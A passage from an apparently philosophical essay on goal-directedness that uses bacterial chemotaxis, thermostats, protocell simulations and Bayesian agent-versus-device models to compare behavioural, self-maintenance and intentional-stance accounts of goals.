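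By these conditions, a thermostat whose heater cannot keep up with a severe frost is not pursuing a goal, because failing does not make it do anything different. *E. coli* comes only somewhat closer to meeting them. It adjusts its tumbling as its surroundings change, but its chemotaxis network has no other method to use if running and tumbling fails. Barandiaran and Rama wrote their conditions for animals with nervous systems, so a defender of the view who wants to include bacteria needs weaker ones.

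### A cell steered by its metabolism

The clearest case for the view would be a cell whose need for food directly controls its movement. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo simulated a simple cell of this kind, a protocell, in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*. The protocell contains a catalyst that turns two resources, one supplying material and the other energy, into waste and more of the catalyst. The catalyst also breaks down, so the metabolism stops if either resource is missing for too long.

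The protocell has no receptors or methylation. Its probability of tumbling at each step is proportional to the amount of catalyst it contains. A well-fed protocell therefore tumbles so often that it hardly moves, while a hungry one makes long runs until it happens to reach a better place. Goldstein and Soyer's simulated bacteria had evolved the same strategy, but their signalling pathways did not depend on metabolism.

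In the first experiment, 100 protocells started evenly spaced on a square and gathered where the two resources were most concentrated. When the researchers spread a second pair of usable resources over the whole square, the protocells had enough everywhere and stopped gathering. In another experiment, two kinds of food were in different corners. When a chemical blocked the use of one kind, the protocells left it but still gathered at the other.

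The protocells also moved away from a poison, although nothing in them detected it, because it slowed their metabolism, which made them run. One food attracted only protocells that had earlier passed through a strip containing a chemical they needed to digest it. In the last experiment, the concentrations of two resources rose in different directions, and there was a patch of toxin. The protocells gathered where the combination sustained their metabolism, not where either resource was most concentrated.

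In this model, whether a chemical attracts a protocell depends on how the chemical affects its metabolism at the time. The protocell can therefore avoid a poison that neither it nor any ancestor has met, which fits the idea that its present needs determine what is good for it. But the researchers chose to link the catalyst to tumbling, so a supporter of the historical view can reply that they supplied the goal.

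The model shows only that such a mechanism could work. The researchers chose its reaction rates by hand to produce these effects and did not test how much the results depend on them. They also let the protocells move without using energy and gave them food that never ran out. *Azospirillum brasilense*, another swimming bacterium, behaves similarly in some respects. Blocking its ability to metabolize an attractant eliminates its attraction to that chemical but not to others.

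*E. coli*'s receptors respond to attractants whether or not the cell can use them, but the bacterium may have a second mechanism for chemotaxis that depends on metabolism. Fumarate, a product of its metabolism, acts directly on the motors and makes tumbling more likely. Strains without most of the usual signalling pathway can still show a limited form of chemotaxis. As of 2010, nobody had tested whether fumarate is responsible.

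### Sensing food or sensing hunger

Egbert (2013), in *Bacterial Chemotaxis*, asked which kind of sensing keeps a cell alive more often. Egbert's model has two variables, the concentration of food and the amount of metabolites (the chemicals that make up the cell's metabolism). Metabolites turn food into more metabolites but also decay. The cell starves if they run out and bursts if too many accumulate. Egbert acknowledges that death by overfeeding may be rare or absent in modern bacteria. Without it, a cell could simply seek as much food as possible.

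A simple equation behaves in the same general way. Let F be the concentration of food and A the amount of metabolites, with

dA/dt = A(FA − A² − 1)

For a living cell, A stays constant when F = A + 1/A. If F is 2.5, this happens at A = 0.5 and A = 2. A cell that starts with A above 0.5 approaches A = 2, and one that starts with A below 0.5 dies unless it finds more food. If F is below 2, every cell eventually dies. Egbert calls a state viable if the cell would survive with the food supply unchanged, and precarious if it would not.

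The cells in the comparison could move towards more or less food at a limited speed, and each followed one of four rules.

| What the cell senses | What it does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Food | Moves towards a fixed concentration of food | Can leave rich surroundings before it has recovered from hunger |
| Metabolites | Seeks more food when they are low and less when they are high | Can take in too much food and burst |
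| Change in metabolites | Seeks more food when they are falling and less when they are rising | Survives more often, but may settle close to death |
| Both food and metabolism | Responds to the change in metabolites when they are low, and to food when they are high | Survives most often and usually settles in a safer state |

In the simple equation, sensing only food can kill a cell. Suppose the cell's target is F = 2.5, and it starts with A = 0.4 in a place where F is 3.5. It would recover if it stayed there, because A needs to be only about 0.31. If it moves to its target before A reaches 0.5, it starves. Egbert calls such behaviour "suicidal". Reaching the target counts as success by the standard of a reference value, even though it is a mistake by the standard of the cell's own survival.

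The rule that used only the level of metabolites had the opposite weakness. A hungry cell in rich surroundings kept seeking food until its metabolites were plentiful, and then could not reduce its food supply fast enough to avoid bursting. But some hungry cells in poor surroundings survived under this rule, whereas they responded too slowly when they sensed only food. Overall, cells that sensed only food survived from more starting conditions. Sensing food directly has another advantage outside this comparison, because a cell can find food by following a trace too faint to affect its metabolism.

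The combined rule had six adjustable values, while the others had two each. Egbert tuned all four rules for survival, so some of the combined rule's advantage may have come from its extra flexibility. A combined rule is also likely to do well because growth depends on both the food outside the cell and the state of the metabolism inside, and a cell that senses only one of them will sometimes respond wrongly.

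Egbert suggests starving or overfeeding real bacteria before placing them in a gradient. In the simulations, cells that sensed only food headed for the same concentration no matter how hungry they were, while the other cells moved differently depending on their metabolic state. The experiment could show how much the steering of a bacterial species responds to the cell's own needs.

### Moving an entity to test it

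Bourrat and Barron propose a thought experiment for finding candidates for goal-directedness. We imagine putting an entity at a random place in its normal biological environment and ask whether it can maintain itself and, where applicable, reproduce. If it can do so only when it occupies a particular place in a larger system, any goal more plausibly belongs to that system.

A human gene fails the test of maintaining itself after being moved, because the cell will generally not copy or repair it away from its place on a chromosome. Most organs fail because a surgeon would have to connect them to blood vessels and nerves. Free-living cells pass, and so do many insect colonies, such as the honeybee colonies that beekeepers routinely move. Some retrotransposons, stretches of DNA that copy themselves into other parts of the genome, also pass if the relevant environment is the cell, because they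 carry the instructions for the enzymes they need.

*E. coli* as a whole meets the self-maintenance requirement, but its chemotaxis network does not. The network's receptors work only in the cell membrane, and even when correctly assembled, CheA, CheY and the other proteins cannot make their own replacements without the cell's protein-making machinery. On this view, any goal of chemotaxis would therefore belong to the bacterium, even though the network contains the whole methylation loop and its set-point.

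Bourrat and Barron restrict their test to biology, but we can also apply it to a thermostat. A battery-powered thermostat might last for years anywhere in a house, but it would not repair a corroded contact, and failure to repair damage is one of their reasons for excluding the gene. The thermostat therefore fails the test. A pebble can last far longer, but it also fails because it does nothing to maintain itself.

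Bourrat and Barron treat an entity that passes their test as only a candidate for having a goal. They leave open whether it has one, partly to avoid the dispute over whether bacteria represent their surroundings. They also accept that choosing the relevant environment is somewhat arbitrary. The choice is especially hard for the chance-formed *E. coli*, because they define a normal environment by what an entity typically encounters, and a cell one second old has encountered almost nothing. We could use the environment of ordinary *E. coli*, but then a test of what the cell can do now would depend on facts about other cells.

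### Fires and other self-sustaining processes

A candle flame melts wax, vaporises it and burns the vapour, and the heat keeps the process going. If this stops, the flame ceases to exist. A burning branch can also start new fires almost anywhere in a dry forest, so a fire seems to pass Bourrat and Barron's test as well as a bacterium does. Bourrat and Barron avoid this result only by excluding non-living systems from the start.

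One response is to require resilience. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a description of a research project in Brussels, counts only organizations that can maintain themselves despite disturbances. This excludes a convection cell, a circular current in liquid heated from below, because a small drop in the temperature difference may destroy it. A large forest fire is harder to exclude because it can survive a rain shower or a change of wind.

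Under the organizational account, a system needs more than self-maintenance to have goals. Mossio and Bich also require a network of constraints that depend on one another, and they think it highly unlikely that anything outside biology has one. A flame sustains itself but has little internal structure of this kind. Mossio and Bich acknowledge that the status of simpler self-organizing systems is still controversial.

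*On the naturalisation of teleology* (2022) supports the objection with the example of autocatalysis, in which a chemical helps to produce more of itself. It argues that such reactions meet the definition of autopoiesis, or self-production, but have no purpose. The Egbert protocell has an autocatalytic reaction at its core, so a defender of the view needs to explain what the protocell has that the same reaction in a test tube lacks.

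### Regulating one's own maintenance

Bich (2024) argues in *Organisational teleology 2.0* that earlier versions of the organizational account focused too narrowly on how a system produces its parts. He holds that a purposive system must also control its internal processes and behaviour to maintain itself. The reaction in the test tube slows as its ingredients run out, and nothing responds to the slowdown, whereas a slower metabolism makes the protocell tumble less, so it moves on and may find more food.

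If the protocell tumbled at a fixed rate, its metabolism would still sustain itself wherever the protocell happened to find enough food, but its movement would no longer depend on its needs. On this version of the view, the movement would then have no goal. A fire also lacks a goal, because although it helps sustain itself by drawing in air as it burns, no part of it detects that fuel is running low and slows the burning. A thermostat lacks one for a different reason, which is that its existence does not depend on the temperature it regulates.

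Defenders disagree about whether regulation must involve the outside world to count as agency. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, report that Moreno separates the processes that make an organism from those that manage its dealings with its surroundings, and finds agency only in the second, whereas they find it in both. For example, a cell adds more unsaturated fatty acids to its membrane when the membrane stiffens, and more saturated ones when it becomes too fluid. This adjustment happens inside the cell, but it is regulation that helps keep the cell alive, so it seems to meet Bich's condition.

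In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) identify a problem with the requirement. They accept that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all behave stably while the norms that govern them have different origins. But they warn against assuming that agency simply appears once matter is alive, without explaining how it could emerge gradually. Regulation helps with this problem because a chemical system could acquire it one connection at a time.

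### A robot that recharges itself

A cleaning robot that returns to its charging station whenever its battery is low regulates something it needs, and it stops working if it fails to recharge. Defenders of the view usually reply that the stopped robot is still intact and its owner can start it again, whereas a bacterium that stops maintaining itself falls apart. But laboratories keep *E. coli* frozen for years with its metabolism halted, and many of the cells revive when thawed. The ability to stop and start again therefore does not separate robots from bacteria.

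Defenders have a better reply, which is that the robot keeps itself charged but does not maintain its own body. It does not make its battery or wheels, whereas a growing bacterium makes nearly all its own parts. If engineers built a robot that produced and replaced its parts, and regulated its behaviour to keep doing so, defenders should accept that it had goals. Barandiaran and colleagues' definition allows this.

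A critic can object that where a machine's parts come from doesn't affect how it finds its charging station. An engineer could explain the self-building robot's route and the ordinary robot's route in the same way. A defender of the view has to say that building itself changes what reaching the station means for the robot, even if it doesn't change the route.

### Sterility and self-destruction

A mule cannot reproduce, but it feeds, heals and avoids danger like other animals. It passes Bourrat and Barron's test because they include the phrase "where applicable", so self-maintenance is enough without the ability to reproduce.

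Mayr's salmon is a harder case for this view because Pacific salmon die soon after spawning, so swimming upstream does not help the fish maintain itself. A defender can say that the salmon's organization continues in its offspring. But to explain why a fish would benefit its offspring at the cost of its own life, we would probably appeal to natural selection, and the view was supposed to attribute goals to an individual without relying on its ancestors.

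Occasional harm is easier to explain than repeated harm. A hungry cell may die because it leaves rich surroundings too early, but the rule it followed often keeps cells like it alive, so its behaviour can still have survival as its goal. Barandiaran and Rama explain differently why some animals repeatedly harm themselves. A habit strengthens the nerves and muscles that produce it, so it can maintain itself even if it damages the body. They think a single habit is more like a parasite than an agent, but a large web of habits can form an identity with its own goals. A smoker's desire for a cigarette could belong to such an identity.

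Suppose a mutation reverses *E. coli*'s response to attractants, so that the cell swims away from food with as much persistence and plasticity as a normal cell shows in swimming towards it. On the behavioural view, the mutant's goal is to reach places with less food. On the view that goals depend on self-maintenance, it still has the goal of staying alive, and its steering works against that goal.

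## The view that goals belong to the description

Defenders of the behavioural and self-maintenance views disagree about the goal of the mutant *E. coli* that swims away from food, but they agree about all its movements and the chemistry behind them. On a fifth view, there is no further fact for them to disagree about. Saying that a system has a goal is choosing a way to describe it, and the description is good if it lets us predict what the system does with little effort.

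Someone who knows only that a thermostat "wants" 20 °C can predict that an open window will make the heater run more and a crowd of guests will make it run less. They do not need to know whether the thermostat contains a metal strip or a chip. A physicist could make the same predictions from the wiring, but would have to start again for each new design. Assuming a goal saves a great deal of work, even though the goal is not an extra part or force inside the thermostat.

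Even if goals belong to the description, they are not a matter of taste. For a thermostat set to 20 °C, "it wants 20 °C" predicts the heater's behaviour and "it wants 25 °C" does not, and that would be true even if nobody used either description.

### Dennett's three stances

Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics and what we know about the thing's material. From the design stance, we rely on what its parts are for and assume that they work. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and work out what it would do given its beliefs and desires.

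*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of Dennett's examples. Saying that a thrown stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws serve us better. A program that plays Go is at the other extreme. Part of AlphaGo chooses moves without looking ahead, and a mechanical description of that part would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is very short. Dennett called the thermostat the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The paper explains that it is a borderline case because the mechanical rule "if the temperature is too low, start heating" is about as simple as the goal "keep the temperature close to the chosen value".

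The intentional stance has a similar advantage with bacteria. If we assume that a bacterium wants more attractant and can tell whether conditions are improving, we can predict that it will extend its run when the concentration rises. This prediction holds for both *E. coli* and *Bacillus subtilis*, even though attractant inactivates CheA in *E. coli* and activates it in *B. subtilis*.

In their 2020 essay *Cognition all the way down*, Levin and Dennett extended this way of thinking to cells and tissues, presenting them as agents with their own agendas. Bourrat and Barron find Dennett's involvement surprising. The essay presents its agents as fully natural mechanisms but sometimes reads as though cells really have goals, whereas Dennett's stances justify talk of goals only by how well it predicts and explains.

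### Where the observer draws the boundary

Samengo (2017) argues in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior* that an observer also decides where an agent begins and ends. In goal-directed behaviour many starting states lead to the same outcome, so the outcome does not reveal the starting state. A room that began at 15 °C and one that began at 25 °C both end up between 19 and 21 °C. But the fundamental laws of physics are reversible, so a complete description of the room, the heater and the air outside would still distinguish the two cases. The convergence appears only when we describe the room alone.

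Samengo illustrates this with Maxwell's demon, an imaginary creature that controls a small door between two chambers of gas. It lets molecules through only from right to left, so the gas gradually collects on the left. An observer who ignores the demon could say that the gas wants to shrink, and would predict its behaviour well. If the demon stopped working at weekends, this description would start to fail, and the observer would need a more complicated one. Samengo concludes that attributing a goal is worthwhile when the simplicity of the description outweighs the errors it causes.

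A marble in a bowl also ends up at the bottom from many starting points, and under Samengo's argument an observer can give it a goal. She thinks people usually don't do so when the source of the order is obvious, as the slope of the bowl is. This explains why we intuitively distinguish the marble from the thermostat. It also implies that a thermostat should seem less purposeful to an engineer who knows its circuit thoroughly.

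### Fact, bias or heuristic

Okasha asks whether biologists who attribute goals are reporting objective facts, showing a human bias or using a valuable heuristic. He answers separately for three kinds of attribution.

Biologists and philosophers have applied "goal-directed" to processes as different as the growth of an embryo, the control of body temperature and a salmon's journey. Okasha doubts that these form a natural kind. We learn nothing about how a salmon finds its stream by studying how a salamander regrows a leg. Psychologists have found that people see purposes from an early age, even where there are none, so the processes may have nothing in common except that we see purpose in them. Okasha would accept goal-directedness as an objective property if all these processes depended on an inner state that represents the goal. An electronic thermostat has such a state, but *E. coli*'s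 chemotaxis network does not seem to, since no molecule in it represents the set-point.

The second kind of attribution concerns animals that may act on beliefs and desires. Okasha thinks some of these attributions are probably true, such as those made about scrub jays, which delay hiding food when other birds are watching. But he warns against trusting appearances. Experiments show that *Portia* spiders, whose long detours to reach prey look planned, choose each direction by a simple rule about horizontal lines in their field of view.

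Evolutionary biologists make the third kind when they treat an organism as an agent trying to survive and reproduce. Okasha regards this as a useful heuristic because it conveys that an organism's traits mostly serve one overall goal, which a list of functions omits. He calls this unity of purpose, and it can break down. An ant infected with the liver fluke *Dicrocoelium dendriticum* forages normally by day, but every evening it climbs a blade of grass and clamps itself to the tip, where a sheep may eat it and help the parasite complete its life cycle. A biologist who assumed the ant had a single goal would misunderstand its behavior.

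### Agent or device

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. Their observer considers two hypotheses. A device follows a table that gives an action for each situation. An agent has a goal and usually takes the best action for reaching it, with occasional errors. Let D be the probability of the observed behaviour if the system is a device, averaged over all the tables the observer considers, and let A be its probability if the system is an agent, averaged over all the goals. If the observer starts with no preference, Bayes' rule gives

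P(agent) = A/(A + D)

One test of this idea used a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle could be described either as a device that reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, or as an agent that aims for any one of the balloons.

| Path of the triangle | Better hypothesis | How many times more probable it makes the path |
|---|---|---|
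| In circles for 25 steps | Device | Over 200 million |
| Straight to a balloon | Agent | About 940 |
| To a balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | Agent | About 98,000 |
| Random for 100 steps | Device | About 12 |

In another test, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Whether the observer classed it as an agent or a device depended on which kinds of agent the observer considered. The triangle's steps strongly favoured the device hypothesis if agents had to keep the same goal throughout, but favoured the agent hypothesis just as strongly if agents could change goals.

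A simplified version of the method shows why the thermostat is a borderline case. An observer notes once a minute whether the room is above or below 20 °C and whether the heater is on. The observer considers four possible devices, whose rules are to keep the heater always on, always off, on only below 20 °C or on only above it. There are also four possible goals, which are to make the room as warm as possible, as cool as possible, as close to 20 °C as possible or as far from 20 °C as possible. The observer treats the four rules as equally likely, does the same for the four goals, and expects devices and agents to make errors at the same rate. Each rule produces exactly the actions that best serve a different one of the goals. A and D are therefore equal whatever the thermostat does, and the probability that it is an agent stays at 1/2 however long the observer watches.

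If the observer dismisses the fourth goal as too strange, each of the others has a prior probability of 1/3. After many observations of a normal thermostat, the probability that it is an agent approaches

(1/3)/(1/3 + 1/4) = 4/7

or 57 per cent, although nothing about the thermostat has changed.

### Several goals for one thermostat

Suppose the observer has decided that the thermostat is an agent and now wants to identify its goal. As long as the room and the sensor are at the same temperature, the thermostat would act the same way whether its goal was to keep the room at 20 °C or to keep the sensor at 20 °C. Observations made under this condition, however many, would not change the odds between the two goals.

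As in Powers's test, a lamp beside the sensor can help distinguish a goal about the sensor's temperature from one about the room's. Suppose the lamp keeps the sensor at 21 °C while the room is at 18 °C, with the set point between them, and the thermostat makes an error one time in a hundred. If the heater is off at the next two observations, that result is 0.99²/0.01², or 9,801, times as probable if the goal concerns the sensor as it is if the goal concerns the room.

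However, this calculation assumes that the thermostat knows the room's temperature. A thermostat that aims to keep the room at 20 °C and believes that its sensor shows the room's temperature will also leave the heater off. An observer can often keep attributing the same goal to a system by changing the beliefs attributed to it. Even after Powers's test, someone who takes the intentional stance can therefore say that the thermostat is trying to warm the room but is mistaken about its temperature.

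### Reading beliefs into a machine

*Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021), by Nathaniel Virgo, Martin Biehl and Simon McGregor, sets out when a system's internal states can count as beliefs. An interpretation assigns to each internal state a set of probabilities for something outside the system. It is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system to a new state, the new state's probabilities match those obtained by using Bayes' rule to update the old state's probabilities on that input.

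Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, added goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which an agent must choose actions without seeing the state of the world directly. A reward for each combination of state and action defines the goal. A machine counts as solving the problem if its states have a consistent interpretation as beliefs and its outputs are the best actions given those beliefs. Unlike in Dennett's proposal, the observer must already know how the machine works inside, and checks whether the interpretation is consistent with those workings rather than whether it improves predictions.

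Consider a thermostat with only two internal states. It enters state C after a cold reading and turns the heater on, and it enters state W after a warm reading and turns the heater off. We can interpret it as assuming that the room is equally likely to be cold or warm each minute, whatever happened before, and that the sensor is right 90 per cent of the time. After a cold reading, the probability that the room is cold is

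(0.9 × 0.5)/(0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.9

We can read state C as 90 per cent confidence that the room is cold, and state W as 90 per cent confidence that it is warm. If the reward is 1 for heating a cold room or leaving a warm one alone, and 0 otherwise, the thermostat always chooses the best action.

This interpretation's model of the room is wrong, because a heater affects the temperature in the next minute. Biehl and Virgo allow this, since they require beliefs to be consistent but not correct. But many other interpretations are equally consistent. If we assume the sensor is always right, the same two states represent certainty. If we replace "the room is cold" with "the occupant is unhappy", the calculation stays the same but the thermostat has a different goal.

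The definition is even more permissive if it accepts any of several equally good actions. If we describe a world with only one possible state, so there is nothing to learn, and give the same reward whatever the machine does, then every output is a best choice and any machine of the kind Biehl and Virgo consider counts as an agent. To avoid this, an observer has to restrict which goals are allowed, and the machine's workings do not determine that restriction. Biehl and Virgo present their definition only as an example of how to make the idea precise, and say they did not choose their assumptions to describe living things realistically.

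A later paper in the same line of research, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), interprets a system's outward behaviour without reference to its internal state. This is closer to how people use the intentional stance, since we attribute goals to animals without knowing what their neurons are doing. It also leaves out any evidence from internal states that could help in choosing between interpretations.

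### Predicting how *E. coli* should sense

If many goals fit what a system has already done, a better test of a goal is whether assuming it predicts something new. For two mathematical models of *E. coli*, researchers assumed a goal, calculated the best way to achieve it and compared the result with measurements.

In *Optimal Noise Filtering in the Chemotactic Response of Escherichia coli*, Burton Andrews, Tau-Mu Yi and Pablo Iglesias assumed that the cell's goal is to estimate the attractant concentration as accurately as possible. The best averaging time balances smoothing out random binding at the receptors against keeping up with the cell's turns. They first checked in simulations that the averaging time affects how well cells climb the gradient. In one set of conditions, the simulated cells climbed the following distances in 80 seconds.

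| Approximate averaging time | Distance climbed |
|---|---|
| 25 seconds | About 90 micrometres |
| 1.25 seconds | 213 micrometres |
| 0.29 seconds | 249 micrometres |
| 0.14 seconds | 169 micrometres |
| 0.07 seconds | About 70 micrometres |

They then used the Kalman filter, a method that engineers developed for extracting a signal from noise in navigation, to calculate the best averaging time for estimating the concentration. The result agreed well with the best averaging time for climbing. Both times became longer when they increased the noise and shorter when they made the cells turn more as they swam.

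The predicted response matched measurements of living bacteria reasonably well for one concentration and gradient, but the best averaging time depends strongly on both. Andrews and colleagues found that their detailed model of the cell was optimal only where the concentration rises by about 18 per cent of its average value per micrometre. The concentration around a cell swimming directly up such a gradient at 20 micrometres per second would more than quadruple in a second. The gradient is about 180 times as steep as the one in a later model by Nakamura and Kobayashi, *Optimal sensing and control of run-and-tumble chemotaxis* (2021), which describes its values as biologically realistic. The match may therefore be partly due to the choice of conditions.

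The model can be tested. If natural selection has tuned the averaging time, mutants with more or less CheR or CheB than ordinary cells should not climb as far up a chemical gradient.

### Predicting how it should steer

Nakamura and Kobayashi modelled steering as well as sensing. They assumed that the cell's goal is to swim as far up the gradient as possible while limiting the effort of controlling its tumbles, and that early progress counts for more than later progress. With their fitted values, a micrometre gained after 109 seconds counts for 37 per cent of one gained immediately. The goal they assumed does not include staying near a peak, which can require a different strategy.

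The cost measures how far the tumble rate R departs from a constant reference rate R₀. Leaving aside the discount for time, it accumulates at an average rate of

R ln(R/R₀) − (R − R₀)

If R₀ is 1 per second, an idealized swimmer that tumbles 0.8 times per second going up and 1.2 times per second going down climbs at 4 micrometres per second, with an average control penalty of 0.020 per second. At tumble rates of 0.6 and 1.4, it would climb at 8 micrometres per second, with a penalty of 0.087. Doubling the climbing speed roughly quadruples the penalty, so the best strategy adjusts the tumble rate only moderately unless the penalty on control is small.

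In the optimal strategy, the cell needs to track only one quantity, the probability Z that it is swimming down the gradient. The higher Z is, the more often the cell should tumble. Nakamura and Kobayashi found that the equations for Z have the same form as the standard equations for receptor activity. Z corresponds to activity, and a term that predicts the effect of the cell's own turns corresponds to the methylation level. On this interpretation, low receptor activity represents a high probability that the cell is swimming up the gradient.

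The theory also predicts how the rate of methylation depends on receptor activity. Nakamura and Kobayashi compared the predicted curve with earlier measurements after adjusting three parameters. Both curves slope gently around an activity of 1/2 and steeply near 1. Biologists suspected that the steep part came from the phosphorylation of CheB but did not know what purpose it served. The model suggests that it quickly returns the cell's estimate towards even odds when the cell is almost certainly going the wrong way, since the cell will soon tumble and its next direction is unknown. An earlier version of their theory, which ignored steering, had produced a symmetrical curve that fitted the data only after they rescaled activity.

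The assumed goal accounts well for the shape of the feedback but poorly for the set-point and the tumble rate, two of the best-known numbers in chemotaxis. In Nakamura and Kobayashi's formula, the methylation rate is zero only when Z is 1/2, because a cell with no information is equally likely to be going up or down. The measured rate is zero at an activity of about 0.3. The fitted values also give a reference rate of 0.023 tumbles per second, or one every 43 seconds, while real cells tumble about once a second. Nakamura and Kobayashi did not test the model against measurements of the motors, because it treats tumbles as instantaneous and the measurements record how long they last.

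Henry Mattingly and colleagues took a related approach in 2021 in a paper whose title states their conclusion, *E. coli chemotaxis is information-limited*. An information-limited cell could make excellent use of the little information it has, even though its receptors miss much of what is available from the surrounding molecules. An observer who assumed that the cell's goal was to climb the chemical gradient would then predict how it steers much better than how it senses.

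### Is there a research programme?

Bourrat and Barron cite DiFrisco and Gawne's 2025 paper, *Biological agency: A concept without a research program*, as a recent defence of biologists' traditional caution about goals. The title's charge that the concept lacks a research program is serious for the view that goals belong to descriptions, because on this view the only reason to attribute a goal to a system is that doing so leads to new predictions.

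The chemotaxis models are a partial answer to this objection. By assuming a goal, Andrews and colleagues predicted how mutants would climb gradients, and Nakamura and Kobayashi found a possible reason for the shape of a curve that others had already measured. But these results came from precise assumptions about noise, cost and the value of early progress, and neither model would change if we removed the word "agent" from its description. The objection is therefore stronger against agency as a general concept than against assuming a particular goal and calculating its consequences.

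Bourrat and Barron defend the practice within limits. They contrast explanations that mention a purpose with algorithmic explanations, which go through a mechanism step by step. An algorithmic explanation of the heart would fill a book, while "the heart is for pumping blood" is often all anyone needs. The short version can be useful even for things that, like the heart, fail their test for what could have goals. It can also suggest hypotheses about a mechanism that nobody has worked out yet.

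Bourrat and Barron warn that goals used as shorthand can fail outside the conditions in which they worked, and that people may come to take them literally. Biologists once thought that the role of worker bees was to serve the queen and raise her offspring, which hid the fact that the workers collectively control the queen. Bourrat and Barron partly agree with Levin and Dennett that biologists can be too afraid to attribute goals, but think that attributing them to everything is at least as harmful.

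*E. coli* swims towards methylaspartate, a chemical it cannot eat. The description "*E. coli* seeks food" suggests that it should ignore such a chemical. Saying that it climbs gradients of whatever activates its attractant response is less memorable but predicts the behaviour correctly.

### What a good fit is evidence for

Natural selection could produce the same fit without the cell having any goal. If ancestors that climbed gradients well left more offspring, selection would tend to bring averaging times and tumble rates close to their best values. Nakamura and Kobayashi expect organisms to have efficient search strategies for this reason.

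Selection also helps explain the cases that do not fit. Someone who thinks the bacterium's goal is to feed can explain its attraction to methylaspartate by supposing that it falsely believes the chemical is food, but this is an extra assumption made after the fact. A biologist can use selection to explain why the cell makes this particular mistake. Its ancestors had receptors for aspartate, a chemical they could use, and methylaspartate binds to the same receptors.

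A good fit directly supports the claim that the present mechanism is close to the best one for a certain task, but it does not prove past selection. An *E. coli* cell that formed by chance would fit both models exactly as well as an ordinary cell, because the models depend only on how the cell works now.

Some things are optimal without having a goal or a history of selection. A chain hanging between two nails takes the shape that puts its centre of gravity as low as possible. We can predict this shape by assuming that the chain aims for the lowest possible centre of gravity, which may be easier than calculating the forces on every link. If a system has a goal whenever assuming one successfully predicts its behaviour, then the chain has a goal.

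A defender could accept this, as McShea and Babcock accept that a marble has a goal to a very small degree. Or the defender could reply that the intentional stance attributes beliefs as well as desires, and that beliefs can be false. A lamp can mislead a thermostat about the room's temperature, and methylaspartate can mislead a bacterium about food, but nothing can mislead a chain about its own height. This reply separates the chain from the two controllers, but it relies on their sensors, which they have regardless of how an observer describes them.

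## Which goal chemotaxis would have

When an *E. coli* cell swims up a gradient of aspartate, its goal could be steady receptor activity, a rising concentration, arrival at the peak, nourishment or survival. In nature these usually occur together, because a cell that climbs the gradient reaches plentiful aspartate, eats it and survives to divide. To tell these possible goals apart, experimenters have to create conditions in which a cell can achieve one without another.

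The goal of chemotaxis would depend on which of the five views is right. It would be a concentration or a place on the behavioural view, receptor activity on the broad version of the feedback view, food on the historical view, and survival on the self-maintenance view. On the view that goals belong to descriptions, the best candidate is the goal that lets us predict the most.

Steady receptor activity is a poor candidate for the goal of swimming. Neumann and colleagues kept cells on a glass slip, and the cells restored their activity without swimming. When a cell does swim up a gradient, its activity stays below the set-point the whole way.

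### Attractants that do not feed the cell

In 1969 Julius Adler published experiments showing, as Egbert recounts, that some chemicals attract *E. coli* even though the cell cannot metabolize them, while some that it can metabolize do not attract it. Cells with mutations that stopped them from using an attractant still swam towards it. Cells also followed an attractant when another food already surrounded them. Adler concluded that the cell responds to the chemical itself and not to any benefit from it.

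*Azospirillum brasilense* gives nearly the opposite results. According to *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, it is not attracted to chemicals that resemble its foods but that it cannot metabolize, and a second usable food abolishes its attraction to every attractant studied. The better a chemical supports its growth, the more strongly it attracts the cell. The goal "nourishment" therefore predicts *A. brasilense*'s movements well but *E. coli*'s less well, so the answer may not be the same for all chemotactic bacteria.

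Food may still matter to *E. coli* despite Adler's results. *Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) reviews several studies in which the strongest attractants within a chemical class were also the ones that bacteria preferred to consume. Bacteria that evolved the ability to digest a pollutant apparently evolved attraction to it too. However, Desmond's *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* cites a 2022 review that found a very noisy relation between how strongly a compound attracts bacteria and how much it helps them grow.

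A receptor in the soil bacterium *Pseudomonas putida* shows how an imperfect match can arise. *Metabolic Value Chemoattractants Are Preferentially Recognized at Broad Ligand Range Chemoreceptor* reports tests of 15 closely related compounds, only one of which supported growth. That compound occupied half the receptors at 7 micromolar, while the others needed an average of 63 micromolar. The receptor is therefore about nine times as sensitive to the useful compound, but a high enough concentration of a useless one will still attract the cell.

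Bacteria may follow some attractants for reasons other than food. *Bacillus subtilis* appears to follow amino acids and ethanol because they lead to plant roots and decaying matter, regardless of their value as nutrients. *E. coli* gathers where there is more potassium, which cells need but cannot use as a source of carbon. In *Potassium-mediated bacterial chemotactic response*, a 30 millimolar dose of potassium chloride produced about as strong a response as 0.1 millimolar methylaspartate. Communities of bacteria attached to surfaces release potassium, so a cell that follows it may reach other bacteria rather than food.

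### Climbing a gradient and staying at the peak

Clark and Grant showed in *The Bacterial Chemotactic Response Reflects a Compromise Between Transient and Steady State* that, in a simple model of *E. coli*, climbing a gradient quickly conflicts directly with staying at the peak.

In the model, a cell swims up or down a line, and its chance of tumbling depends on the concentrations it has recently met. Each past moment has a weight w(t), where t is how long ago it was. If the weight is positive, a high concentration at that moment makes the cell less likely to tumble now, and if it is negative, more likely.

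Suppose all the weights are positive. If two cells tumble at the same point and leave in opposite directions, the one going up the gradient meets more attractant and runs for longer, so a newly released population drifts up the gradient. But when two cells pass each other, the one going down has met more attractant in the recent past, so it is less likely to tumble. In the long run this second effect determines where the cells are, and they collect where attractant is scarce.

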